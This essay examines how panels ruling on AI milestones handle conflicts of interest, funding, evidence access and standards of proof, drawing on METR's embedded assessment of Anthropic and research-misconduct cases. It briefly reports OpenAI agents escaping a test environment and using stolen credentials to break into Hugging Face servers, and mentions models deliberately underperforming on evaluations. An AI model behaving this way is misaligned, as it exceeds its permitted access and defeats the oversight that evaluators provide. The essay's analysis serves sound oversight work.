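On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The ties Ahmed describes are indirect, so a panelist might in good faith leave them off her disclosure form. For example, a researcher whose institute gets money from a donor who also invested in Anthropic might not list that donor, because she has no contract with Anthropic and owns no shares in it.

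The General Assembly had assumed from the beginning that members would have conflicts, so the acknowledgement is less dramatic than it sounds. The United Nations argues on its website that having members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests helps keep the panel's advice impartial. It adds that no UN office reviews or approves the findings, which addresses the worry about political interference. Disclosure only partly addresses industry ties, because it changes nothing until someone acts on it, and the resolution does not specify who should do so or when.

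### AEF-1 and its critics

Third-party evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that test AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which ends with a checklist. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum.

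One of the independence tests that Bak-Coleman quotes requires that the company that made the system had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The others require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, including any equity stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator, and to say whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

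The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026, sets out stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what an evaluator finds.

In a blog post on 28 November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argued that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he published his objections to it in a second post on 3 December. He complained that the standard's 39 references are nearly all about AI and ignore the long literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. He also described a hypothetical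 case. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from a charity run by their father, who has been asked to invest in the company. While he is evaluating the company's model, it offers him a job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would pick up any of this.

His objection about recent employment is the strongest. The word "simultaneously" leaves out someone who left the company last week. Scientific journals usually set a period instead, and PNAS, which he quotes, asks authors about the previous 48 months. He cites a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and another who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report on a model he had helped to assess. Neither example shows that the findings were wrong, but a reader would still want to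 know about these ties, and one added question would bring them out.

When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, an evaluator involved was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, and the checklist had no question about job talks. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but an evaluator with something to hide could have given the same "No" and disclosed nothing more. Even with disclosure, someone was still helping to judge a company while hoping to work for it.

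Bak-Coleman also points out that the rule against controlling an evaluator applies only to the company being evaluated, so a rival could control the evaluator. In November OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of the evaluators working inside the company, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum's September letter partly addresses this problem by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier company, but it would probably still allow a rival to hold a small stake.

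Bak-Coleman's invented case about family and donors shows that someone can always get around a checklist by moving an interest one step beyond the last question. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts would cover the sister's shares and the father's charity if the evaluator took it seriously. Letting outsiders challenge what an evaluator left out would help more than adding relatives to the list. Bak-Coleman also objects that a company's control over future access can shape an evaluator's findings, which no declaration form can fix.

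### A confidential panel at NeurIPS

In May 2026, four Oxford researchers proposed stricter rules under which NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, would examine the evidence behind claims in papers, for example that a model is below a danger threshold (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). A confidential panel would review evidence that is too dangerous to publish. In the pilot, the panel would take at most five papers per round.

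The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Academics could join only if they had received no funding from a frontier AI laboratory in the previous 24 months. Staff of national AI safety institutes would also be eligible. Researchers from evaluation organisations could join if no single AI developer supplied most of their employer's money. The paper's main text is stricter than this appendix and excludes evaluation organisations. Industry researchers could advise on a submission without voting if nobody on the panel had the expertise, and the panel's published statement would record their input.

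A member would have to recuse herself from a submission on any of four grounds:

- she had co-written a paper with the submitters in the past five years
- she had a funding relationship with the submitting organisation, now or in the past 24 months
- she owned more of its shares than an ordinary index fund would give her
- a member of her immediate family worked there

The panel would publish the names or roles of recused members with each ruling. This would let outsiders spot patterns that they couldn't see from a general promise of recusal.

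To keep review anonymous, panel members would receive the evidence without the authors' names, so they could not know when to recuse themselves. The host institution, which handles the files and knows the names, would have to check them against the members' declarations. Recusals could also deplete the panel, and the proposal has no alternates. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the laboratories. If each of seven members independently had a 30 percent chance of a conflict with a given submission, four or fewer would be left about 35 percent of the time.

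The recusal grounds also do not cover ties to the submitter's rivals. A safety institute researcher who left OpenAI last month could review a claim by Anthropic, but under the heart association's rule she could not vote on it.

### One candidate under three sets of rules

Suppose a company claims that its model has reached a milestone, and the panel that will rule on the claim is considering Maya Lind, a fictional machine learning professor, as a member. She worked for the company until 14 months ago and has sold her shares in it. Three years ago she wrote a paper with two of its scientists. Her brother still owns shares, and the company's head of research has begun talking to her about coming back. The table applies the UN panel's rules, the AEF-1 tests that Bak-Coleman quotes, and the appendix of the NeurIPS proposal, as though each governed this panel.

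| | UN panel | AEF-1 | NeurIPS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked there until 14 months ago** | Declares it to the UN | No specific question | Barred for 10 more months, if salary counts as funding |
| **Paper with its scientists** | Declares it if it may affect her impartiality | No specific question | Recusal for 2 more years |
| **Brother's shares** | Declares them if they may affect her impartiality | No specific question | Not a ground for recusal |
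| **Talks about a job** | Declares them if they may affect her impartiality | No specific question | Not a ground for recusal |
| **Result** | Seated, with a vote | Seated, with a general duty to disclose | Not seated, or seated but recused from this case |

Only the NeurIPS rules would keep Lind from ruling on her former employer's claim, because of her old job and an old paper. If she had left the company two years earlier and never written the paper, all three sets of rules would let her vote on the claim while she negotiated a job there. Her brother's shares may matter less than those negotiations, since she would gain nothing directly if the shares rose.

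Older institutions already have rules on job negotiations. The IPCC's policy counts a pending application as a current interest. US law treats an FDA adviser who is negotiating for a job with a company as sharing that company's financial interests, so she must stay out of any decision that affects the company unless she has a waiver. A milestone panel could adopt the same rule and also require members to report any approach from an interested party within a day or two, including those they turn down.

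## Money, access and the power to investigate

Even if none of a panel's five members has Maya Lind's ties to the company, which were shares, a past job and talks about a new one, somebody still has to pay them, give them staff, hand over the evidence and decide whether to reappoint them. If the claimant does all of that, it can influence the ruling without influencing any member. Research misconduct is the best-documented precedent, because universities usually investigate their own researchers and several of those investigations have publicly gone wrong.

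### Universities investigating their own researchers

When someone accuses an American researcher of making up data, the researcher's university normally begins with an inquiry, a short check on whether the accusation deserves a full investigation. The university picks the people who conduct the inquiry, and it has usually shared in the grants and publicity that the disputed work brought in.

Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, reported in *Nature* in October 2020 that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen conducted electricity without resistance at about 15°C, though only under enormous pressure. Physicists had wanted a room-temperature superconductor for decades, so the result would have been a milestone. Others soon questioned the data. Rochester held three inquiries from 2021 onwards, and none led to a full investigation. *Nature* nevertheless retracted the paper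 in September 2022. Six months later it published a second room-temperature claim from Dias, about a compound of lutetium, which it retracted in November 2023 after most of his co-authors asked it to.

By then the US National Science Foundation, which had funded Dias, had ordered Rochester to investigate properly. The university recruited outside scientists, who spent about ten months on the case and compared published results with raw measurements. In February 2024 they concluded that Dias had more likely than not committed misconduct on all 16 allegations they examined. Dias denied wrongdoing, and the public saw the details only because the investigators' report surfaced in his lawsuit against the university. Rochester had run the inquiries and also recruited the outside investigators, so who appointed them can't explain the different result. The more likely explanation is that a funder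 with power over Rochester's grants had demanded a full investigation, and that the investigators examined the raw data closely.

In 2015 the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm rejected an outside expert's correct finding of misconduct against one of its surgeons, Paolo Macchiarini. Macchiarini, whom the institute hired in 2010, had become famous for replacing patients' windpipes with plastic tubes seeded with their own stem cells. He operated on three patients at the university's hospital in 2011 and 2012, and all three later died. In 2014 four doctors there complained that his papers described the patients as doing far better than their medical records showed. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala, to examine the papers, and in May 2015 he reported that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. But the decision belonged to the institute's vice-chancellor,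 Anders Hamsten, who cleared Macchiarini that August and acknowledged only that some of the work fell short of the institute's standards.

A Swedish television documentary about the operations reopened the case in January 2016. Hamsten resigned in February, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. In October 2017 a national expert group found misconduct in six papers, and in June 2018 the institute's new head agreed, three years after Gerdin had found misconduct. Gerdin was plainly competent and had no stake in the outcome, but the institute had kept the final decision for itself, despite having hired Macchiarini and celebrated his work.

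Stanford's trustees faced a harder version of the problem because the researcher under suspicion was the university's president. In November 2022 the student newspaper, *The Stanford Daily*, reported signs of altered images in papers that Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, had co-written. The trustees set up a committee of their own members to oversee an inquiry. The newspaper soon reported that one committee member, Felix Baker, ran an investment firm with about $18 million in Denali Therapeutics, a biotech company Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded, and Baker left the committee.

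The committee hired a law firm team led by a former federal judge, and five eminent scientists examined the papers. In July 2023 the scientists reported that they had found no evidence that Tessier-Lavigne falsified data or knew that anyone else had. But they found apparent manipulation by others in laboratories he ran, and faulted him for not correcting errors decisively. He announced that he would step down as president and retract or correct five papers.

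Although Baker would never have judged an image himself, his position mattered because the trustees on the committee chose the lawyers and supervised the work. A panel's conflict rules therefore need to cover its overseers as well as its members. The investigation also had limited access to evidence. *The Stanford Daily* reported that some people with relevant knowledge declined to talk because the investigators would not promise them anonymity, so the panel's five scientists could not consider their accounts.

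### Sweden's national board

Sweden responded to the Macchiarini affair by moving misconduct cases from universities to the national board described earlier. Anyone may report a case directly to the board, so doctors like the four at the Karolinska no longer need their employer's cooperation to get a hearing. Universities must by law give the board the documents it asks for and access to computers used in the research. If the board had existed in 2015, Hamsten would have had no power to clear Macchiarini.

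The board decides at most a few dozen cases a year and finds misconduct in a minority of them. These figures are little evidence of whether it judges better than universities did. Its cases include weak suspicions that universities might once have dropped quietly, so even a strict board would be expected to have a low rate of guilty findings. A better test would have the board and a university committee decide the same cases independently, but nobody seems to have run one. The board also rules only on misconduct, and sends research that is merely careless back to the university.

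The government pays for the board and appoints its members, and most Swedish universities are themselves state agencies. A minister who wanted to protect a prestigious university could in principle underfund the board or appoint timid members. But either would be a clumsy way to influence a single case, and much harder than what Hamsten did with one decision.

### METR inside Anthropic

No national board rules on AI companies' claims about their own models. The nearest thing so far is an evaluator that works inside the company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29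 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

METR saw training measurements, computing budgets, headcounts, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a model that did not yet exist. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR's staff did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

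METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing some of the research. It started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into a single score for each model. Anthropic has its own version, which covers models it has not released. To put those models on the same timeline as the public ones, METR used the day when most Anthropic employees could first use them. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then.

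The figure is more uncertain than its 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

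METR therefore weighed the index together with the interviews and internal measurements. Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which Brinsa reports METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up overall progress by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for training runs.

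Most of the evidence behind that judgment is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR said the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the topics it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

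The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since details that helped rivals go faster would add to the danger METR was measuring. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and the redactions protect its commercial lead. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. Outsiders can't tell whether each redaction fits the reason given. A charter could let a neutral person, bound to secrecy, read the redacted passages and rule on each one.

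When a panel must answer yes or no, evidence missing from the public report could decide the result. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at about a doubling of the earlier pace, and the published estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader of the public report could reasonably reach either conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026). A sceptic who had read only the public report could dispute her conclusion, but neither of them would have seen the redacted evidence.

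METR's access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but without access METR could not have shown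 how close the figure was.

### Who decides whether the evaluator comes back

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had reached no conclusion on that question. It reported the change but could not insist on the check. METR also disclosed that the team member who had been discussing a job with Anthropic received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

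Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Such pressure can influence even an evaluator acting in good faith. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator has a 90 percent chance of being invited back after each review. It can then expect nine more reviews on average. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next invitation to 70 percent, and the chance returns to 90 percent after that, it can expect seven. An evaluator that sincerely believes its reviews prevent disasters therefore has a reason to soften a paragraph, since it can expect to do two more reviews if it does.

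In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties that close would have to withdraw from an audit.

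On the published record, though, METR does not look timid. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It found the staff survey to be weak evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Three months later Anthropic let METR in for eleven weeks and gave it more access than it had expected. Anthropic's good behaviour in one year can't show what it would do after a report that threatened its share sale, and Gyges's point about authority still holds because Anthropic could have refused.

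Anthropic has since widened the arrangement, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), EconoTimes described a team of six working in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplied. That is convenient, but a company can usually see what people do on its computers, so a panel that wanted to keep its line of inquiry private would need its own equipment.

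Anthropic also named Accenture as an evaluator. The consulting firm had set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, so it may well pass Anthropic's test, but it would probably fail the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, which ruled out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

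### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator working inside a company gets much of its information from staff, who have more to lose than the evaluator does. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

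On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

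OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify which information or which policy. Both accounts could be partly true, since researchers can break a confidentiality rule while doing what their employer asked. Public information does not show how far that happened here.

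Whoever is right, future investigations could become harder. An OpenAI employee who gets a call from METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over sharing information, and may answer narrowly or not at all. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI can't easily dispel that fear without publishing the evidence, which may be confidential.

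A milestone panel would have the same trouble with any claimant's staff. Its charter could list who may speak to the panel and what they may discuss without asking permission. Before the panel meets, the claimant could agree in writing not to discipline anyone for answering within those limits. Staff would also need a way to reach the panel without going through a manager. These rules would protect the claimant too, because an employee who passed on something outside the list could not claim that the rules were unclear.

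### Paying for the panel

METR's case shows that funding and control of information are separate issues, though discussions of independence tend to merge them. Anthropic paid METR nothing but still controlled what METR could see and what the public could read. A panel with a generous, neutral funder would face the same limits if the claimant held all the evidence. The reverse also happens when a company gives full access to its files to an auditor it can replace next year.

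| Arrangement | Who pays | Who could still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant pays | The company making the claim | The claimant, through fees, other contracts and the next invitation |
| Pooled industry fund | AI companies together | Large contributors, and whoever runs the fund |
| Levy | AI companies, because the law requires it | Politicians who set the rate, and companies that lobby them |
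| Philanthropy | Foundations and wealthy donors | Donors, especially those with money in AI companies |
| Legal access powers | Usually taxpayers | The government that decides when to use the powers |

The simplest arrangement is for the claimant to pay the panel, but it has the worst record. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to argue that evaluators should not depend on the companies they judge. When a milestone is part of a contract between two companies, they can reduce this dependence by paying equal fees into a separate account before the panel meets, at a rate that is the same for a yes and a no. The terms that Microsoft and OpenAI published in 2025 did not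 specify who would pay their panel.

Koivula and Tlaie prefer a common fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, close to what a large American company pays its auditor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them, so no company could reward or punish its evaluators. Evaluators would rotate after a set period, much as auditors of companies listed in Britain do. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

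This deals well with one company pressuring one evaluator, but less well with interests that the contributors share, such as the rise in every AI company's value that might follow a ruling that general intelligence had been achieved. Contributions would also be voluntary, at least at first, so if one of five equal contributors left in anger, the budget would shrink by a fifth. Rotation has drawbacks too, since METR's staff needed eleven weeks to understand one company's data, and few other organisations could do the same work.

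Companies that fund a panel through a compulsory levy can't threaten to withdraw their money, but they may still gain influence over the panel. Since 1992 American drug companies have had to pay the FDA fees for reviewing their products, and the fees now cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. Congress has to renew the system every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over terms that include how quickly it will review applications. A panel funded this way could face demands for quick rulings, which would usually favour a company waiting to release a model.

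Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap so far. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support the evaluators that governments now want. Donors can also have a stake in the answer, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Foundation money is less directly tied to the claimant than payment from the claimant itself, but a charter could still ask each funder to declare what it owns.

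### Legal power to demand evidence

Under any of these payment arrangements, a claimant can still refuse to hand over its records unless a contract or law obliges it to. The EU has such a law, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for doing so. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. The Commission could require access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), the computers that run it, and anything the company's own employees can reach.

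A panel could require the company to switch off any logging of the evaluation, because a company that can watch the tests can work out what the evaluators are looking for and adjust the model. METR ran into a related difficulty when it tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. It warned that its tests would not reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

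Uuk supports the access powers but finds the rules on the experts weak. Under the draft, the Commission need only take into account an expert's ties from the previous 12 months. The draft doesn't require experts to declare conflicts, although the Commission's own rules for its scientific panel do. It also leaves out research funding and free computing, which matter more to many academics than a formal contract. Uuk would still admit experts straight from AI companies for the first two years, because so few other people can do the work, and then tighten the rules.

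The draft also doesn't require an evaluation's findings to be published, so the Commission could learn everything that Anthropic redacted without the public learning any of it. Uuk asks for summaries that protect trade secrets, and for a right for outside researchers to submit evidence. The institute has a stake in this, since it campaigns for stricter oversight and would probably be among the first to use that right. Koivula is also a fellow there, so his plan and Uuk's comments are not quite independent.

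These powers take most of the control over evidence away from the claimant. The AI companies and their home governments can instead lobby the Commission about whether to open a case, whom to appoint and how long to give them, since it decides all three. An evaluation under the AI Act would address the Commission's questions about compliance and risk, so two companies in a private dispute over a payment could not use it. They would have to write a right of access into their contract, and a court or an arbitrator would have to enforce it.

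*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urged the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows about its own acceleration. A subpoena would give Congress the redacted material in this case. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and a company that expected Congress to obtain its private files might let the next evaluator see much less.

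## Evidence and the standard of proof

Even a panel that gets every record it asks for will seldom be certain of the answer. Its charter therefore needs a standard of proof, which sets how probable a claim must be on the evidence before the panel may accept it. The right standard depends on how much harm a wrong yes and a wrong no would do, so "more likely than not" may be the wrong choice even though it seems natural.

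### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability, on the panel's evidence, that the claimant has reached the milestone. A false yes costs C1, a false no costs C2, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the panel says yes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it says no, the expected cost is p × C2. Yes is the cheaper answer when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to:

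p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose the milestone is a danger threshold, and a yes obliges a company to add safeguards. If missing a real danger is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the panel should say yes whenever the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 1/(1+4), or 20 percent. Now suppose a yes releases a payment under a contract. If paying wrongly is four times as bad as paying late, perhaps because the money would be hard to recover, the panel should say yes only when the probability that the milestone has been met is above 4/(4+1), or 80 percent.

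If a panel gives one ruling for both the contract and safety, that ruling will be wrong for one of them whenever the probability that the milestone has been met is between 20 and 80 percent. At 50 percent, a yes has an expected loss of 2 for the contract, compared with 0.5 for a no. For safety, the figures are reversed. A single threshold of 50 percent doesn't solve this, because the panel would release payments too early at 60 percent and withhold needed safeguards at 40 percent.

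Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI progress was relevant to both its safety policy and its investors. The policy calls for a low standard of proof, while investors would want stronger evidence before paying more for the shares.

The panel should report a probability and let each user apply its own threshold. A probability of 50 percent would then be enough to trigger safeguards but not a payment. Users have to set their thresholds before they see the panel's number, because a company that hears "60 percent" will find reasons to set the threshold at 55 or 65, depending on which outcome it wants. The parties will also press the panel to adjust its number, since with a threshold of 80 percent, the difference between 79 and 81 could be worth billions. A panel that has ruled only once has no track record to show whether its probabilities are reliable.

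The parties can also disagree about the losses from each kind of error. If a missed danger does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the public would want the standard of proof set at 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. But the company may bear only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger and the whole loss from a false alarm. Counting only its own losses, it would set the standard at 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71 percent. So a company should not be the only one to choose the standard of proof for its own danger threshold.

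### The misconduct standard

American misconduct investigators use the same standard of proof in every case. For biomedical research funded through the Public Health Service, the rule is Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The US Department of Health and Human Services revised it in 2024, and the revision covers allegations that an institution receives from January 2026 onwards. The revised rule sets three requirements for a finding of misconduct. The researcher must have departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field, and must have done so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must also prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not to be true.

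Under the formula, a preponderance of the evidence is the right standard when the two mistakes are equally harmful. That is debatable for misconduct, since a false finding can end a career and a missed one can leave invented results in the medical literature. But nobody can adjust a fixed standard to help a favoured researcher.

Misconduct differs from bad science in the researcher's state of mind. Commenters on the draft asked for help telling careless supervision from reckless supervision, and HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) explains that the department tied "recklessly" to the risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A milestone panel doesn't need to establish state of mind for its main question, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not its maker intended that. The panel could apply the same test, whether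 someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, to a separate charge that a claimant gave it false test results.

In research misconduct cases, the institution or HHS bears the burden of proof, so the researcher wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. The researcher has to prove any affirmative defence, meaning a justification that goes beyond denying the charge. But decision-makers must still consider credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the institution has proved its allegation. When a payment is in dispute, a panel can likewise put the burden on the company that wants the money. If a danger threshold counts as crossed when the panel sees more than a 20 percent chance that it was, the burden in effect falls on the company that denies crossing it, because the panel must be at least 80 percent sure that the company didn't.

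The rule also treats missing records as evidence of misconduct if the researcher deliberately destroyed them after learning of the allegations, or claims to have them and refuses to hand them over. The previous rule, from 2005 and reproduced in Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation*, also allowed a lack of adequate records to be evidence if the researcher was at fault. HHS noted that institutions may still draw adverse conclusions in other situations. The older wording would suit disputes over AI milestones better, because a company that never saved its test logs would have nothing to destroy or withhold. To be fair to the claimant, the charter should specify before testing starts which records to keep.

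### The IPCC's calibrated language

The IPCC has more experience than any other body in telling governments how sure experts are. Its authors use calibrated language, meaning fixed terms tied to stated probabilities or levels of confidence. Guidance from 2010 gives them a confidence scale and a likelihood scale, and they use the likelihood scale for findings to which they can attach a probability. The table shows the likelihood scale's seven main terms and what each would mean for the two bars worked out above.

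| Term | Probability | Safeguards (20% bar) | Payment (80% bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Start | Pay |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Start | Pay |
| Likely | 66–100% | Start | Unclear |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Start | Wait |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unclear | Wait |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Don't start | Wait |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Don't start | Wait |

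If a panel found it "likely" that a company had reached a milestone, the parties would not know whether payment was due. Broad categories like "likely" suit IPCC reports, which thousands of people read for different purposes. A panel whose users have already chosen their probability thresholds should give a figure, or a range that lies entirely above or below each threshold.

The other scale runs from very low to very high confidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Under the guidance, authors use their judgment to set the confidence level for the other seven combinations.

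The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science uses both the likelihood and confidence scales in one sentence. It says it is virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent and intense across most land regions since the 1950s, with high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main driver. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 percent. "High confidence" means that the IPCC judged the evidence and agreement on the cause to be strong. It has no numerical probability, so reading it as 90 percent is a mistake.

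Even probability words with defined numerical ranges are easy to misread. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities the words in sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The answers departed from the IPCC's definitions even when the volunteers had those definitions in front of them. A larger study by Budescu and colleagues in 2014, covering 24 countries, found that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the definitions. An executive who reads "very likely" as 75 percent will wrongly conclude that a panel's finding falls short of an 80 percent standard.

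A panel should report its confidence separately from its probability. Two panels might both put the chance that a milestone was met at 50 percent, one after dozens of tests with mixed results and the other after a single ambiguous test. Users should act the same way on both figures today, but another week of testing could change the second figure substantially.

### Four sources of evidence about AI

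A panel ruling on an AI milestone could draw on public benchmarks, the claimant's own tests and private logs, and tests written for the panel.

Public benchmarks let anyone compare systems, but claimants can tune their models to them, and the score may depend on the setup, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) removes the risk of leaked answers by using problems that nobody has solved, 68 of the 652 listed as open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the others solved none. A system can hardly pass by luck or memory, but the test covers only conjectures that someone can state in Lean.

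A claimant can put far more effort into its own tests than an outsider could. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written results on open problems across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI reported that it had posed about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9 percent. It described 63 percent of the results as full solutions, which would put the rate of full solutions at about 6 percent. A complete Lean proof came with 42 percent of the results, but only ten results came with the prompts. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

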